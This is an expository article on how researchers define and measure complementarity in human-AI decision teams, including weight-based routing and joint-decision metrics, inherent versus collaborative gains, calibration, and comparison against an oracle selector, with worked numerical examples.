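# Across-instance and within-instance complementarity in human-AI teams, and the human and AI strengths behind them

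## What it means for a human-AI team to be complementary

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that make a decision together, such as a radiologist who reads scans with image-recognition software, a judge who sets bail using a computed risk score, or a banker who works from a credit model. The team is complementary when it performs better than either member does alone. Some researchers call this outcome synergy, and others call it complementary team performance. Experimenters have often failed to produce it, even though the two members can correct each other.

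### Tasks, true answers and loss

Most of the research concerns prediction, because predictions can be scored as right or wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) defines a prediction task as a set of instances, or cases, such as a hundred scans or a thousand houses. Every instance has a true answer, which may be unknown at the time of the decision but is known later, through a biopsy or a sale. The human and the AI each answer every instance independently. Some procedure then turns the two answers into a team answer, and a loss function measures how far each of the three answers is from the truth. Averaging over all the instances gives one loss for the human, one for the AI and one for the team, and a lower loss is better.

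In classification, the answer is a label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. In regression, the answer is a number. If a house sells for $300,000 and the AI estimated $270,000, the absolute error is $30,000. Many researchers square the error instead, so that one large miss counts more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

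With *L* for average loss, the team is complementary if

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

On a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, a human-AI team is complementary if it scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose a radiology practice has 100 scans to label. The radiologist alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 75, and the two together get 80. The team is complementary because 80 is higher than 75, the better of the two solo scores.

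The solo scores don't determine how hard it is for a team to outperform both its members. Suppose the radiologist and the AI are both right on 55 scans, only the radiologist is right on another 15, only the AI is right on another 20, and both are wrong on the last 10. The radiologist then scores 70 and the AI 75. A team that always followed the AI would get 20 of the 35 scans where they disagree and score 75. To reach 80, it has to get 25 of those scans, so it must choose between the two answers somewhat better than it would by always trusting the AI. A team that always chose correctly would reach 90. Now suppose instead that the AI is right on all 70 scans the radiologist gets right, plus 5 more. The solo scores are the same, but no way of choosing between the two answers can beat 75, because the radiologist is never right where the AI is wrong.

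### Why beating the human alone is not enough

If the invented team had scored 73 instead of 80, the radiologist would still have improved by three scans, and a study that compared only "with AI" and "without AI" would have reported a success. But the practice would have done better by letting the AI label every scan.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published experiments in which an AI explained its recommendations to people. People did better with this help than without any AI, but in nearly all of the experiments the AI would have done better still on its own. Where a study offered several comparisons, the review used the one in which human and AI were closest in skill, which should have given the team its best chance.

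| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In the house-price experiment, the model's help cut people's average error by $99,000, but that error was still $32,000 higher than if they had used the model's estimates unchanged.

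*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "human augmentation" for a team that outperforms the unaided human and "synergy" for a team that outperforms both of its members. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found augmentation but no synergy on average. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) likewise splits synergy into two inequalities, one comparing the team with the human and the other comparing it with the AI. A team that outperforms whichever member is stronger alone satisfies both.

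A fair objection to holding every team to this standard is that the AI sometimes cannot be used alone. Bansal and colleagues had in mind settings where law or ethics rules out full autonomy. A court that may not hand bail decisions to software still benefits when its judges improve, even if the software would have scored higher. For such a court, augmentation is the practical goal. The court might still want to use the stricter criterion to measure how much accuracy it gives up by keeping the judge in charge.

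### Details that change the verdict

Applying the definition requires specifying what "alone" means. In an experiment with questions on knowledge, long documents and deception, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that individual participants averaged 43.5% correct, while a majority vote among several participants reached 49.9%. Either figure could serve as the human-alone baseline. Their AI answer was also a vote, over 20 responses from GPT-5-mini, and it scored 68.9%. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on restocking decisions, the "human-only" condition gave people the recommendation of a conventional optimisation algorithm, and the "AI-only" condition gave a language model the same. The experiment therefore isolates the value of adding a person to a language model, or a language model to a person, when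 the algorithm's recommendation is already available.

Both experiments met the criterion, but by very different margins, which a yes-or-no test of complementarity doesn't show. The inventory teams scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better solo arrangement, a gain of about 10%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a rule that picked either the human's or the AI's answer to each question scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. On a test set of 952 questions, that is about four more correct answers, few enough that a different sample of questions could easily erase the gain.

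Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to the criterion on this ground and on several others. It ignores the time and effort the gain required. It is relative, so a human and an AI that both perform poorly can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Because it averages over a whole dataset, a team can meet it while doing worse than the AI on some group of patients. Nobody can compute it until the true answers are known, so it can't guide a doctor's decision about a current patient. These are good reasons to report more than whether a team meets the criterion, but they don't undermine the comparison itself, which anyone choosing between deploying a team and deploying the AI alone still has to make.

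The choice of loss can also reverse the result, and Hemmer and colleagues leave that choice to the application. In the example of the 100 scans, a missed tumour might do ten times the harm of a false alarm. The AI's 25 errors might be 1 missed tumour and 24 false alarms, for a total harm of 34. The team's 20 errors might be 4 missed tumours and 16 false alarms, for a total of 56. The team is then complementary when measured by accuracy, but the practice should use the AI alone because it does less harm.

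### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a decision-maker assigns to an answer being right. A decision-maker is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the answers are right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of rain falling on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Teams often use confidence to send a case to whoever is surer, or to give the surer party more say in a joint answer. Both methods go wrong if, when each is "90% sure", the radiologist is right nine times in ten and the AI only six.

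Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a predictor can ignore the evidence entirely and still be perfectly calibrated. If one scan in ten shows a tumour, software that reports "10%" for every scan gets the frequency right but can't help decide which scans need a second look. A team needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was much the same for both, so it gave their rule little useful information. Rescaling the scores may not fix this, since Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that better calibration did not necessarily identify more errors.

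The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, so a team builder cannot assume that the most accurate model's confidence is the most trustworthy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence as stated confidence minus actual accuracy, and found that this gap widened as questions got harder. This is a problem for teams because hard questions are where they most need the AI to signal that someone else should look.

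### Why researchers began to ask about mechanism

By the early 2020s, experiments on human-AI teams had produced mixed results. Some teams outperformed both of their members, but many did not. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) suggested that this was partly because studies rarely stated why a particular person and a particular machine learning (ML) model should do better together. Even in medicine, where some teams had outperformed both doctor and model, published studies often didn't explain why. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether a gain will carry over to another hospital, or to tell whether a failure reflects a problem with the whole idea or just one badly chosen pairing. The final version of the paper appeared in November 2023 at HCOMP, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing.

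One of their two complaints about experimental design was that some experimenters had given untrained crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, jobs that call for deep expertise, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. A novice has no obvious strength to add to a statistical model on such a task, so we learn little from the team's failure about what a judge could add.

The other complaint was that some experiments withheld information that the human would normally have and the model would not. A doctor sees how a patient looks and moves, and a judge learns something from talking with a defendant. Much of this never reaches the model because it is hard to record as data. Showing participants only the fields that the algorithm uses removes one of the best reasons to expect the human to help.

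The complaint about crowdworkers has held up. In their 2021 survey of the field, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues noted that results from crowdworkers might not carry over to judges or doctors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, found that 45% of studies used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. The problem is this mismatch between participants and tasks, not the use of crowdworkers itself. Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 participants on tasks that need no special training (judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering law-school admission questions), paired them with an AI about as accurate as they were, and saw complementary performance in every teaming condition.

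A simplified experiment can understate human performance by withholding useful evidence or overstate it by withholding distractions. Either effect changes the solo human score, which is half of the benchmark. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, agrees with the complaint that laboratory participants see unrealistically tidy inputs, but suggests that this may inflate their scores. Real judges face police reports, victim statements and loosely written clinical assessments, and some of that material is noise. Participants who get only the relevant facts, and in some studies immediate feedback on every guess, may predict better than a working judge does.

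Rastogi and colleagues wanted researchers to name, before running a study, the difference between human and machine that should make the team better, and to fit the form of teamwork to that difference. The request is still timely, as Campagner and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the conditions for synergy had not yet been fully worked out. Rastogi and colleagues distinguished two forms of teamwork, across-instance and within-instance complementarity. In across-instance complementarity, the human and the AI decide different cases. In a radiology practice, for example, the software reports on routine chest X-rays by itself, and the radiologist reads the unusual ones. In within-instance complementarity, both contribute to the same case. For example, the software's estimate from the image and the radiologist's estimate from the image and the patient's history are combined to judge whether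 the patient has a tumour.

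## Across-instance and within-instance complementarity defined

Rastogi and colleagues describe both forms of complementarity using weights. A weight is the share, from 0 to 1, that the human's or the AI's judgment has in the joint decision on a case. The kind of complementarity depends on the pattern of weights over all the cases.

### The joint decision as a weighted average

Suppose a human and an AI each estimate the prices of some houses. For house number *i*, let *h* be the human's estimate, *a* the AI's estimate and *w* the human's weight. The AI's weight is whatever remains, 1 − *w*. The joint decision *d* is

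$$d_i = w_i h_i + (1 - w_i)\, a_i$$

If the human estimates $320,000, the AI estimates $270,000, and the human's weight is 0.6, the joint estimate is $300,000. A weight of 1 would give the human's estimate, and a weight of 0 would give the AI's. This kind of weighted average, called a convex combination, never falls outside the range between the two estimates.

The weight can differ from one case to the next. If every weight is either 0 or 1, one party decides each case alone, and the formula describes routing, also called deferral. If every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, both parties influence every decision. Rastogi and colleagues chose the formula because it covers both arrangements and several earlier models, including software that learns when to defer to a person. It also covers mixtures, as when a practice lets the software report half of its scans alone and averages the two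 judgments on the other half.

The best weights in the framework are those that score highest on an evaluation function, *F*, which measures the overall quality of any way of deciding. *A Unifying Framework for Combining Complementary Strengths of Humans and ML* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses the running example of a doctor and a machine learning system that prescribe HIV treatment. *F* could be the patients' average count of CD4 T cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. It could also subtract the cost of the doctor's time, in which case the best weights would shift towards the machine. Neither the doctor's nor the machine's own objective has to be *F*.

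The best weight for a single house is easy to work out once the sale price is known. Suppose the house sold for $300,000. The human's estimate of $320,000 was too high and the AI's estimate of $270,000 was too low, so a weight of 0.6 on the human gives exactly the right price. If the human had estimated $290,000, both estimates would be too low, and the best weight on the human would be 1, because no weighted average could be closer to the price than the human's own estimate. The best weight is therefore between 0 and 1 when the two err in opposite directions, and either 0 or 1 when they err in the same direction.

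No real team has this hindsight when it makes a decision. Rastogi and colleagues describe their combined decision-maker as an idealisation and warn that a real one may be less accurate. The 2022 version adds that, in practice, whoever sets the weights may have only the machine's data. For instance, a program that allocates scans may have the image but no information about how ill the patient looks.

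That version also assumes that an independent third party combines the two answers and that the human never sees the machine's. Most decision-support software instead shows its answer to a person, who then decides. The formula can still yield a weight in that case. If someone first estimates $320,000, then sees the AI's estimate of $270,000 and settles on $300,000, the implied weight on their first estimate is 0.6. But the person may have reached $300,000 without averaging, for example by rereading the description of the house and noticing that it has no garage.

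### The two metrics

The basic test for complementarity gives only a yes or a no. Rastogi and colleagues therefore defined two metrics, both calculated from the weights. They wanted to distinguish a machine that helps on one case from one that helps on all of them, and to separate routing from joint decisions, because joint decisions may require more interaction between human and machine.

Across-instance complementarity is the variance of the weights. With *n* cases and a mean human weight of *m*,

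$$\text{across} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - m)^2$$

The metric is the same whether it is calculated from the human's weights or the AI's, because one rises by as much as the other falls. It is 0 when the human has the same weight on every case. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the human decides half of the cases alone and the AI decides the other half alone.

Within-instance complementarity is 1 minus the average squared difference between the human's weight and the AI's:

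$$\text{within} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w_i - (1 - w_i)\big)^2$$

The metric is 0 when one party decides each case alone, and 1 when the two have equal weight on every case. If a radiologist and a program had equal say on one scan out of a hundred and the radiologist decided the rest alone, it would be 0.01.

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the metrics with three sets of weights on four equally likely cases. The last row of the table adds a mixed team, in which the AI decides two cases alone and the human and AI have equal weight on the other two.

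| Human's weight on the four cases | Mean weight | Across | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the AI decides every case, so there is no complementarity of either kind. The second row shows pure routing, where either the human or the AI decides each case alone. In the third row, the human's weight is 0.3 and the AI's is 0.7 on every case. The difference is 0.4, and subtracting its square, 0.16, from 1 gives a within-instance value of 0.84. The across-instance value is 0 because the weights never vary.

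The 2022 version of the paper gives across-instance values of 0.75 for the second set of weights and 0.84 for the third. Both are misprints, since the variance of weights between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The version published at HCOMP in 2023 has the correct values, 0.25 and 0.

Other researchers do not always use the two terms this way. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which people with no medical training judged images for skin cancer with advice from an AI. The AI was right on five of the six images that most participants got wrong, and most participants were right on two of the three that the AI got wrong. The paper calls this within-instance complementarity. By Rastogi and colleagues' definitions, it is an opportunity for across-instance complementarity, because people and the AI were good at different images and a router could in principle have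 sent each image to the better judge. The participants did not exploit this opportunity, since with the AI's advice they did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

### How one metric limits the other

The two metrics look like separate measurements, but they are closely tied. Rastogi and colleagues do not state the relation below, which follows from their definitions in a few lines of algebra. For a single case, 1 − (2*w* − 1)² equals 4*w*(1 − *w*), a simplification that does appear in the 2022 version. Averaging over the cases gives four times the mean weight minus four times the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight, in turn, is the variance plus the square of the mean. Therefore

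$$\text{within} = 4\,\big[\,m(1 - m) - \text{across}\,\big]$$

The table confirms this. For the pure router, *m* is 0.5, so the formula gives 4 × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0. For the constant weights of 0.3, it gives 4 × (0.21 − 0) = 0.84, and for the mixed team, it gives 4 × (0.1875 − 0.0625) = 0.5.

If the mean weight stays the same, one metric can rise only if the other falls. Each increase of 0.01 in the across-instance value lowers the within-instance value by 0.04. A study could easily report this as an empirical finding that teams shift from joint decisions to routing as some condition changes, even though the change in one metric follows arithmetically from the change in the other. This constraint applies to at least one of the paper's own simulations, in which human and machine have equally good information and the mean weight should stay close to one half.

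Both metrics can rise together if the mean weight changes. Both are higher in the last row of the table than in the first, because the human goes from having no influence to having some. However, since *m*(1 − *m*) is never more than 0.25, the within-instance value can never exceed 1 minus four times the across-instance value. A team that scores 0.2 on the across-instance metric can therefore score at most 0.2 on the within-instance metric. The two metrics also have different scales, so a score of 0.2 is close to the maximum on the across-instance metric but low on the within-instance metric.

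Neither metric shows whether the human or the AI has more influence. A team with a constant weight of 0.3 and a team with a constant weight of 0.7 both score 0 for across-instance complementarity and 0.84 for within-instance complementarity, although the AI dominates one and the human the other. Reports of these metrics for a hospital or a court should also give the mean weight, because regulators and patients often care about who is deciding.

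### Why a high value does not mean a better team

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes the metrics as measures of how the best joint policy distributes contribution between the two members. This description is more modest than the name "complementarity" suggests, and it is right because the formulas contain weights but no true answers or losses, so they cannot measure whether the division of work helps.

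Suppose the practice with 100 scans, where the radiologist alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 75, randomly assigns 50 scans to each. Half of the weights are 1 and half are 0, so the across-instance value is 0.25, the highest possible. But on average the practice will get only 72.5 scans right, fewer than the 75 it would get by using the AI for all of them.

Less extreme weights have the same problem. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give three invented examples of a doctor who uses an algorithm to make a prediction from medical records. The cases fall into two equally common types. In all three examples, the doctor alone has an average loss of 0.75 and the algorithm alone 0.5, but the team's loss varies. The table below applies the two metrics to the weights in these examples and adds a row that swaps the first example's weights.

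| Who has more weight | Doctor's weight on each type | Team's loss | Across | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker party on each type | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The stronger party (same losses, weights swapped) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The stronger party, smaller differences in skill | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| The stronger party, larger differences in skill | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |

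In the first row, the doctor has most of the weight on the type of case where the algorithm is much better, and the team does worse than either member alone. Swapping the weights makes the team complementary without changing either metric. The last two rows also have identical weights, but only the team with larger differences in skill outperforms the algorithm. Team performance depends on whether the weight goes to the member that is better on that type of case, and on how much better that member is.

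Donahue and colleagues apply their weights to the two losses, whereas Rastogi and colleagues apply theirs to the two answers. This difference matters when a team's weights never vary. Constant weights on the losses give a team loss between the two solo averages, so the team can never beat its better member. With constant weights on the answers, the team sometimes can, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

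With the constant weight of 0.3 on the human, the weighted average is exactly right if the human's estimate for a house is $70,000 too high and the AI's is $30,000 too low. If the AI's estimate is instead $30,000 too high, the average is $42,000 too high, and the AI would have done better alone. Rastogi and colleagues write that their second and third sets of weights both "demonstrate complementarity". Strictly, each set shows a form that complementarity could take, and whether it occurs depends on the errors in the two estimates.

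Their framework has an answer to most of this. They first state the basic test in terms of *F*, and they calculate the metrics for the best weights, not whichever weights a team uses. A random router fails the test and its weights are not the best ones, so its score of 0.25 would not count as evidence of complementarity. The metrics are meant to describe the form of a gain that has already been established.

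This answer works well in a simulation, where the researcher knows the true values and can compute the best weights. It is harder to apply in a working hospital, where an analyst can observe how the staff divide the scans but not how they should. The metrics can still describe the observed division, but to find out whether it helps, the analyst has to measure how well the radiologists and the software each do alone.

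Even the best weights do not determine the size of the gain. Suppose the human and the AI overestimate every house price, so the best weight is always 0 or 1. The human's error is $1,000 smaller on half of the houses, and the AI's is $1,000 smaller on the other half. Choosing the better estimate for each house reduces the average error by $500 compared with using either one throughout. If the differences were $50,000, the average error would fall by $25,000. The metrics are 0.25 and 0 in both situations, although the smaller gain would probably not pay for the human's time.

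### Cases where the weights have no clear meaning

To recover a weight from the answers, one has to rearrange the formula for the joint decision:

$$w_i = \frac{d_i - a_i}{h_i - a_i}$$

When the human and the AI give the same answer, the denominator is 0 and the weight is undefined. If both estimate $300,000, every weighting gives $300,000. For a whole dataset with squared error and one constant weight, Ferrario proves that if the two sets of predictions are identical, the weight has no effect on the outcome and averaging cannot produce a gain.

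A human and an AI rarely predict exactly the same house price, but they often choose the same label. In the example of the 100 scans, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 55 and both wrong on 10. Because there are only two labels, "tumour" and "no tumour", they gave the same wrong label on those 10, so they agree on 65 scans. If a perfect router sends 15 of the other 35 scans to the radiologist and 20 to the AI, the team gets 90 scans right, whatever weights are used on the 65 where the two agree.

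But the metrics depend heavily on that arbitrary choice. If each party has a weight of 0.5 on the agreed scans, the within-instance value is 0.65 and the across-instance value is about 0.09, so the answers count mainly as joint decisions. If the analyst instead credits 35 of the agreed scans to the radiologist and 30 to the AI, the within-instance value falls to 0 and the across-instance value rises to 0.25, so the same answers count entirely as routing.

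An extreme version of the problem occurs in one of Rastogi and colleagues' simulations, when the human and the machine have all the same information. They omit that point from their graphs and set both metrics to 0, reasoning that there is no complementarity to describe. This convention is sensible, but it does not follow from the formulas alone. Because the predictions are identical, equal weights of 0.5 would fit them just as well and would give a within-instance value of 1. A classification study could avoid much of the ambiguity by calculating the metrics only on cases where the human and AI disagree, and reporting the number of those cases.

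Labels cause a second difficulty, because the framework assumes that outcomes are single numbers, and a weighted average of "pneumonia" and "tumour" has no meaning. With two labels, one could code them as 0 and 1, average them, and round the result to the nearer label. But then any human weight below 0.5 produces the AI's label whenever the human and the AI disagree. A team with a human weight of 0.49 on every scan would give the same answers as the AI alone, even though its within-instance value would be 0.9996, almost the maximum.

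Averaging probabilities makes more sense. Suppose the radiologist's probabilities are 50% for pneumonia, 45% for fluid on the lung and 5% for a tumour, while the AI's are 5%, 45% and 50%. With equal weights, the averages are 27.5%, 45% and 27.5%, so the team's most likely diagnosis is fluid, which was neither member's first choice. Ferrario and colleagues say a team can do this, since its members exchange information and may settle on a class that neither proposed at the start. Someone who recorded only the three final labels could not express the team's label as a weighting of the radiologist's and the AI's.

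Combining numerical estimates has a similar limit when both members err in the same direction. If the human estimates $280,000 and the AI $270,000 for a house that sells for $300,000, no weighted average can exceed $280,000. But the AI's figure might prompt the human to check the listing, find that both had overlooked a new extension, and raise the estimate to $300,000. Both contributed to the answer, so in ordinary language this is collaboration on a single case, but the framework excludes it because reaching $300,000 would take a human weight of 3 and an AI weight of −2. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and leave to later research the settings where the best combination lies outside the range of the two original answers.

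## Choosing one of two answers and producing a third

If both members of a team underestimate a house's price, choosing between their estimates or averaging them will still give a price that is too low. Hemmer and colleagues build their account of complementarity around this limit, separating the errors a team could avoid by choosing the better of two existing answers from those it could avoid only with a new answer, better than both. They also distinguish the gain available to a team from the gain it achieves. Rastogi and colleagues' weights describe how much each member contributed to an answer, whereas Hemmer and colleagues compare the quality of that answer with the quality of the ones the members gave alone.

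### Inherent and collaborative potential

A perfect team would have a loss of 0, so the most a team can gain over its better member is that member's entire loss. Hemmer and colleagues call this the complementarity potential:

$$CP = \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

Call the member with the lower average loss the stronger member, *S*, and the other the weaker member, *W*. The weaker member may still have the better answer on many individual cases. The inherent potential is the average amount the team would gain by switching to the weaker member's answer whenever that answer is better:

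$$CP_{\text{inherent}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ \ell_i^{S} - \ell_i^{W})$$

The collaborative potential is the average loss that remains even after perfect choosing:

$$CP_{\text{collaborative}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\ell_i^{S},\ \ell_i^{W})$$

The two parts add up to the total because the stronger member's loss on each case equals the loss that choosing the better of the two answers would remove plus the loss that would remain.

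Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases, each with several possible answers and one right one. Working alone, the AI errs on 13 cases and the human errs on 15. Both err on 5, so the human is right on the other 8 that the AI gets wrong. As a count of errors rather than an average, the potential is 13, of which 8 is inherent and 5 is collaborative.

The team can get those last 5 cases right only by producing a new answer. In Hemmer and colleagues' example, a radiologist diagnoses a malignant tumour and an AI reports no cancer, but the right diagnosis is a benign growth. A program that receives only these two labels and picks one will be wrong. If the radiologist sees which parts of the X-ray the AI relied on, or the AI receives the patient's history, the two may reach the right diagnosis together.

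### The part a team realises

The complementarity effect is the gain the team actually achieves, which is the stronger member's average loss minus the team's. With ℓᵀ for the team's loss on a case, Hemmer and colleagues' case-by-case formulas reduce to

$$CE_{\text{inherent}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ \ell_i^{S} - \max(\ell_i^{W}, \ell_i^{T})\big), \qquad CE_{\text{collaborative}} = CE - CE_{\text{inherent}}$$

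When the team improves on the stronger member's answer, the part of the gain that brings it up to the quality of the weaker member's answer is inherent, and any further gain is collaborative. If the team does worse than the stronger member on a case, the shortfall counts as a negative collaborative gain.

Hemmer and colleagues give their 25 cases to a hypothetical team that errs on 9.

| Who is right alone | Cases | Team is right | Change from the AI alone |
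|---|---|---|---|
| The AI (on 2 of these, the human too) | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Only the human | 8 | 3 | +3 |
| Neither | 5 | 3 | +3 |
| All cases | 25 | 16 | +4 |

The team gets 4 more cases right than the AI, or 31% of the potential gain of 13. The inherent effect is 3, from the 3 cases where the team adopted the human's right answer. The collaborative effect is 1, because the team found 3 right answers that neither member had but got 2 cases wrong that the AI had right.

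The minus sign makes the collaborative effect hard to interpret. On the 2 spoiled cases, the team may have produced a new wrong answer, or it may have picked the human's wrong answer over the AI's right one. Suppose a router sends the human all 8 cases that only the human gets right, but also 4 that only the AI gets right. It gains 4 cases overall, and the formulas divide this into an inherent effect of 8 and a collaborative effect of −4, although the human and the AI never collaborated. The average collaborative effect was negative in every condition of Hemmer and colleagues' two experiments, but that figure alone cannot show whether people reasoned badly with the AI's advice or chose the wrong one of the two answers.

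### The ceiling on choosing

An oracle selector is an imaginary router with access to the ground truth, so it always picks the better of the two answers. Shi and colleagues express its advantage with two quantities: opportunity (Ω), the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and risk (*R*), the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong.

The AI alone is right on the cases that both get right plus the risk cases. The human alone is right on the cases that both get right plus the opportunity cases. The oracle selector is right on all of these, so it beats the AI by Ω and the human by *R*. Its lead over the better of the two is therefore

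$$\text{gain of the oracle selector} = \min(\Omega, R)$$

In the 25-case example, the opportunity is 8 cases and the risk is 10. The oracle selector gets 20 right, which is 8 more than the AI and 10 more than the human, so choosing between their answers can gain at most 8 cases over the AI alone. This maximum equals the inherent potential, as it always does when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

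A real router has to find the opportunity cases without knowing the correct answers. Its gain over the AI is the number of opportunity cases it sends to the human minus the number of risk cases it sends there. If it sends the human 6 of the 8 opportunity cases and 2 of the 10 risk cases, it gets 4 more cases right than the AI would alone. If it decides by coin toss, it sends on average 4 opportunity cases and 5 risk cases, and gets one fewer case right than the AI.

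The ceiling depends on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap. Shi and colleagues measure this with the excess joint error, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the 25-case example, the human errs on 60% of cases and the AI on 52%, so with independent errors both would be wrong on 31.2% of cases, or about 7.8. Both are actually wrong on 20%, or 5 cases, so the excess is −11.2 percentage points. With the same solo scores but independent errors, the ceiling would drop from 8 to about 5.2.

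### Joint decisions with inherent gains

Inherent gains do not correspond exactly to across-instance complementarity, nor do collaborative gains to within-instance complementarity. The table shows two cases where the true value is 100 and the team averages the human and AI estimates. The AI is more accurate than the human over the whole task, and the loss is the absolute error.

| Human | AI | Average | Errors of human, AI and team | Inherent gain | Collaborative gain |
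|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 140 | 115 | 10, 40, 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 130 | 105 | 20, 30, 5 | 10 | 15 |

In both cases the human's weight is 0.5, so Rastogi and colleagues' within-instance metric has its maximum value of 1. The team also gains 25 over the AI in both. But in the first case the whole gain is inherent, because the average is still worse than the human's own estimate. In the second, the average is better than both estimates, so 15 of the 25 is collaborative.

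The first gain is classed as inherent, but a router would not necessarily have achieved it. A router would have gained 30 by picking the human's estimate and nothing by picking the AI's. Averaging gained 25 without anyone having to know which estimate was better, so it can capture inherent potential when there is no reliable signal for choosing.

The split also depends on the rest of the dataset. If the human were the stronger member over the whole task, the first case would have an inherent effect of 0 and a collaborative effect of −5, because the team's error of 15 exceeds the human's error of 10. The same joint decision would then count as a loss instead of a gain, even though the estimates and the average are unchanged.

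If a team shows a positive collaborative effect on even a single case, it must have done more than choose between the two original answers. The effect requires an answer better than both, which a router can never produce.

### Measuring a team against the oracle selector

The usual criterion compares the team with whichever member is better on average. Ferrario compares it with whichever member is better on each case, which makes the oracle selector the opponent:

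$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\ell_i^{\text{human}}, \ell_i^{\text{AI}}) - L_{\text{team}}$$

The team meets this stricter standard only if Ψ is above 0. The first term is Hemmer and colleagues' collaborative potential, so Ψ equals the complementarity effect minus the inherent potential. A team must therefore gain more than perfect choosing would have. The hypothetical team with 9 errors gained 4 cases, while perfect choosing would have gained 8, so the team passes the usual test but falls 4 cases short on the stricter one.

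Ferrario proves that no rule that picks one of the two answers can pass, whatever the task, the loss function or the skill of the members. On each case the rule's answer is either the human's or the AI's, so its loss is at least as large as the smaller of their two losses, and its average loss is therefore at least as large as the average of those smaller losses. The same holds for longer chains of people and AI systems, such as an expert and an assistant who settle on an answer and then consult an AI, as long as every step picks one of its two inputs.

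Among researchers, "appropriate reliance" means following an AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. A person who did this perfectly would only tie with the oracle selector, which is by definition the best possible picker. In one of Ferrario's examples, a perfect picker reduces the average loss from 2 to 0, which is a gain of 2 on the usual benchmark and 0 on the stricter one.

### Why blending can win on prices but not on yes-or-no questions

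Averaging two numerical estimates can beat the oracle selector because the truth can lie between them. Take two houses, with all figures in thousands of dollars:

| | Sale price | Human | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 300 | 320 | 270 | 295 |
| House B | 400 | 430 | 380 | 405 |

Under squared error, the human's losses on houses A and B are 400 and 900 and the AI's are 900 and 400, so each averages 650. The oracle selector takes the human's estimate for house A and the AI's for house B, and its average loss is 400. The plain average of the two estimates misses by 5 on each house, so its average loss is 25.

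If the human's weight is the same on every case, Ferrario's formula for the weight with the lowest squared error is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - a_i)(y_i - a_i)}{\sum_i (h_i - a_i)^2}$$

where *h* is the human's estimate, *a* the AI's and *y* the truth. For the two houses it gives 0.5. A result below 0 means that the AI should have all the weight, and a result above 1 means that the human should. Blending can beat the oracle selector only when the result lies between 0 and 1, and even then it may not.

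The numerator is positive when the human's departures from the AI tend to point towards the truth. The departures must also be large enough, because if the human corrects the AI in the right direction but consistently stops short of the truth, the best weighted average is the human's own estimate. Ferrario illustrates both conditions by pairing a model that predicts Californian house prices with artificial "human" estimates placed at chosen distances and directions from the model's. Blending beat the oracle selector only when the human estimates lay in the opposite direction to the model's errors and far enough from the model's estimates.

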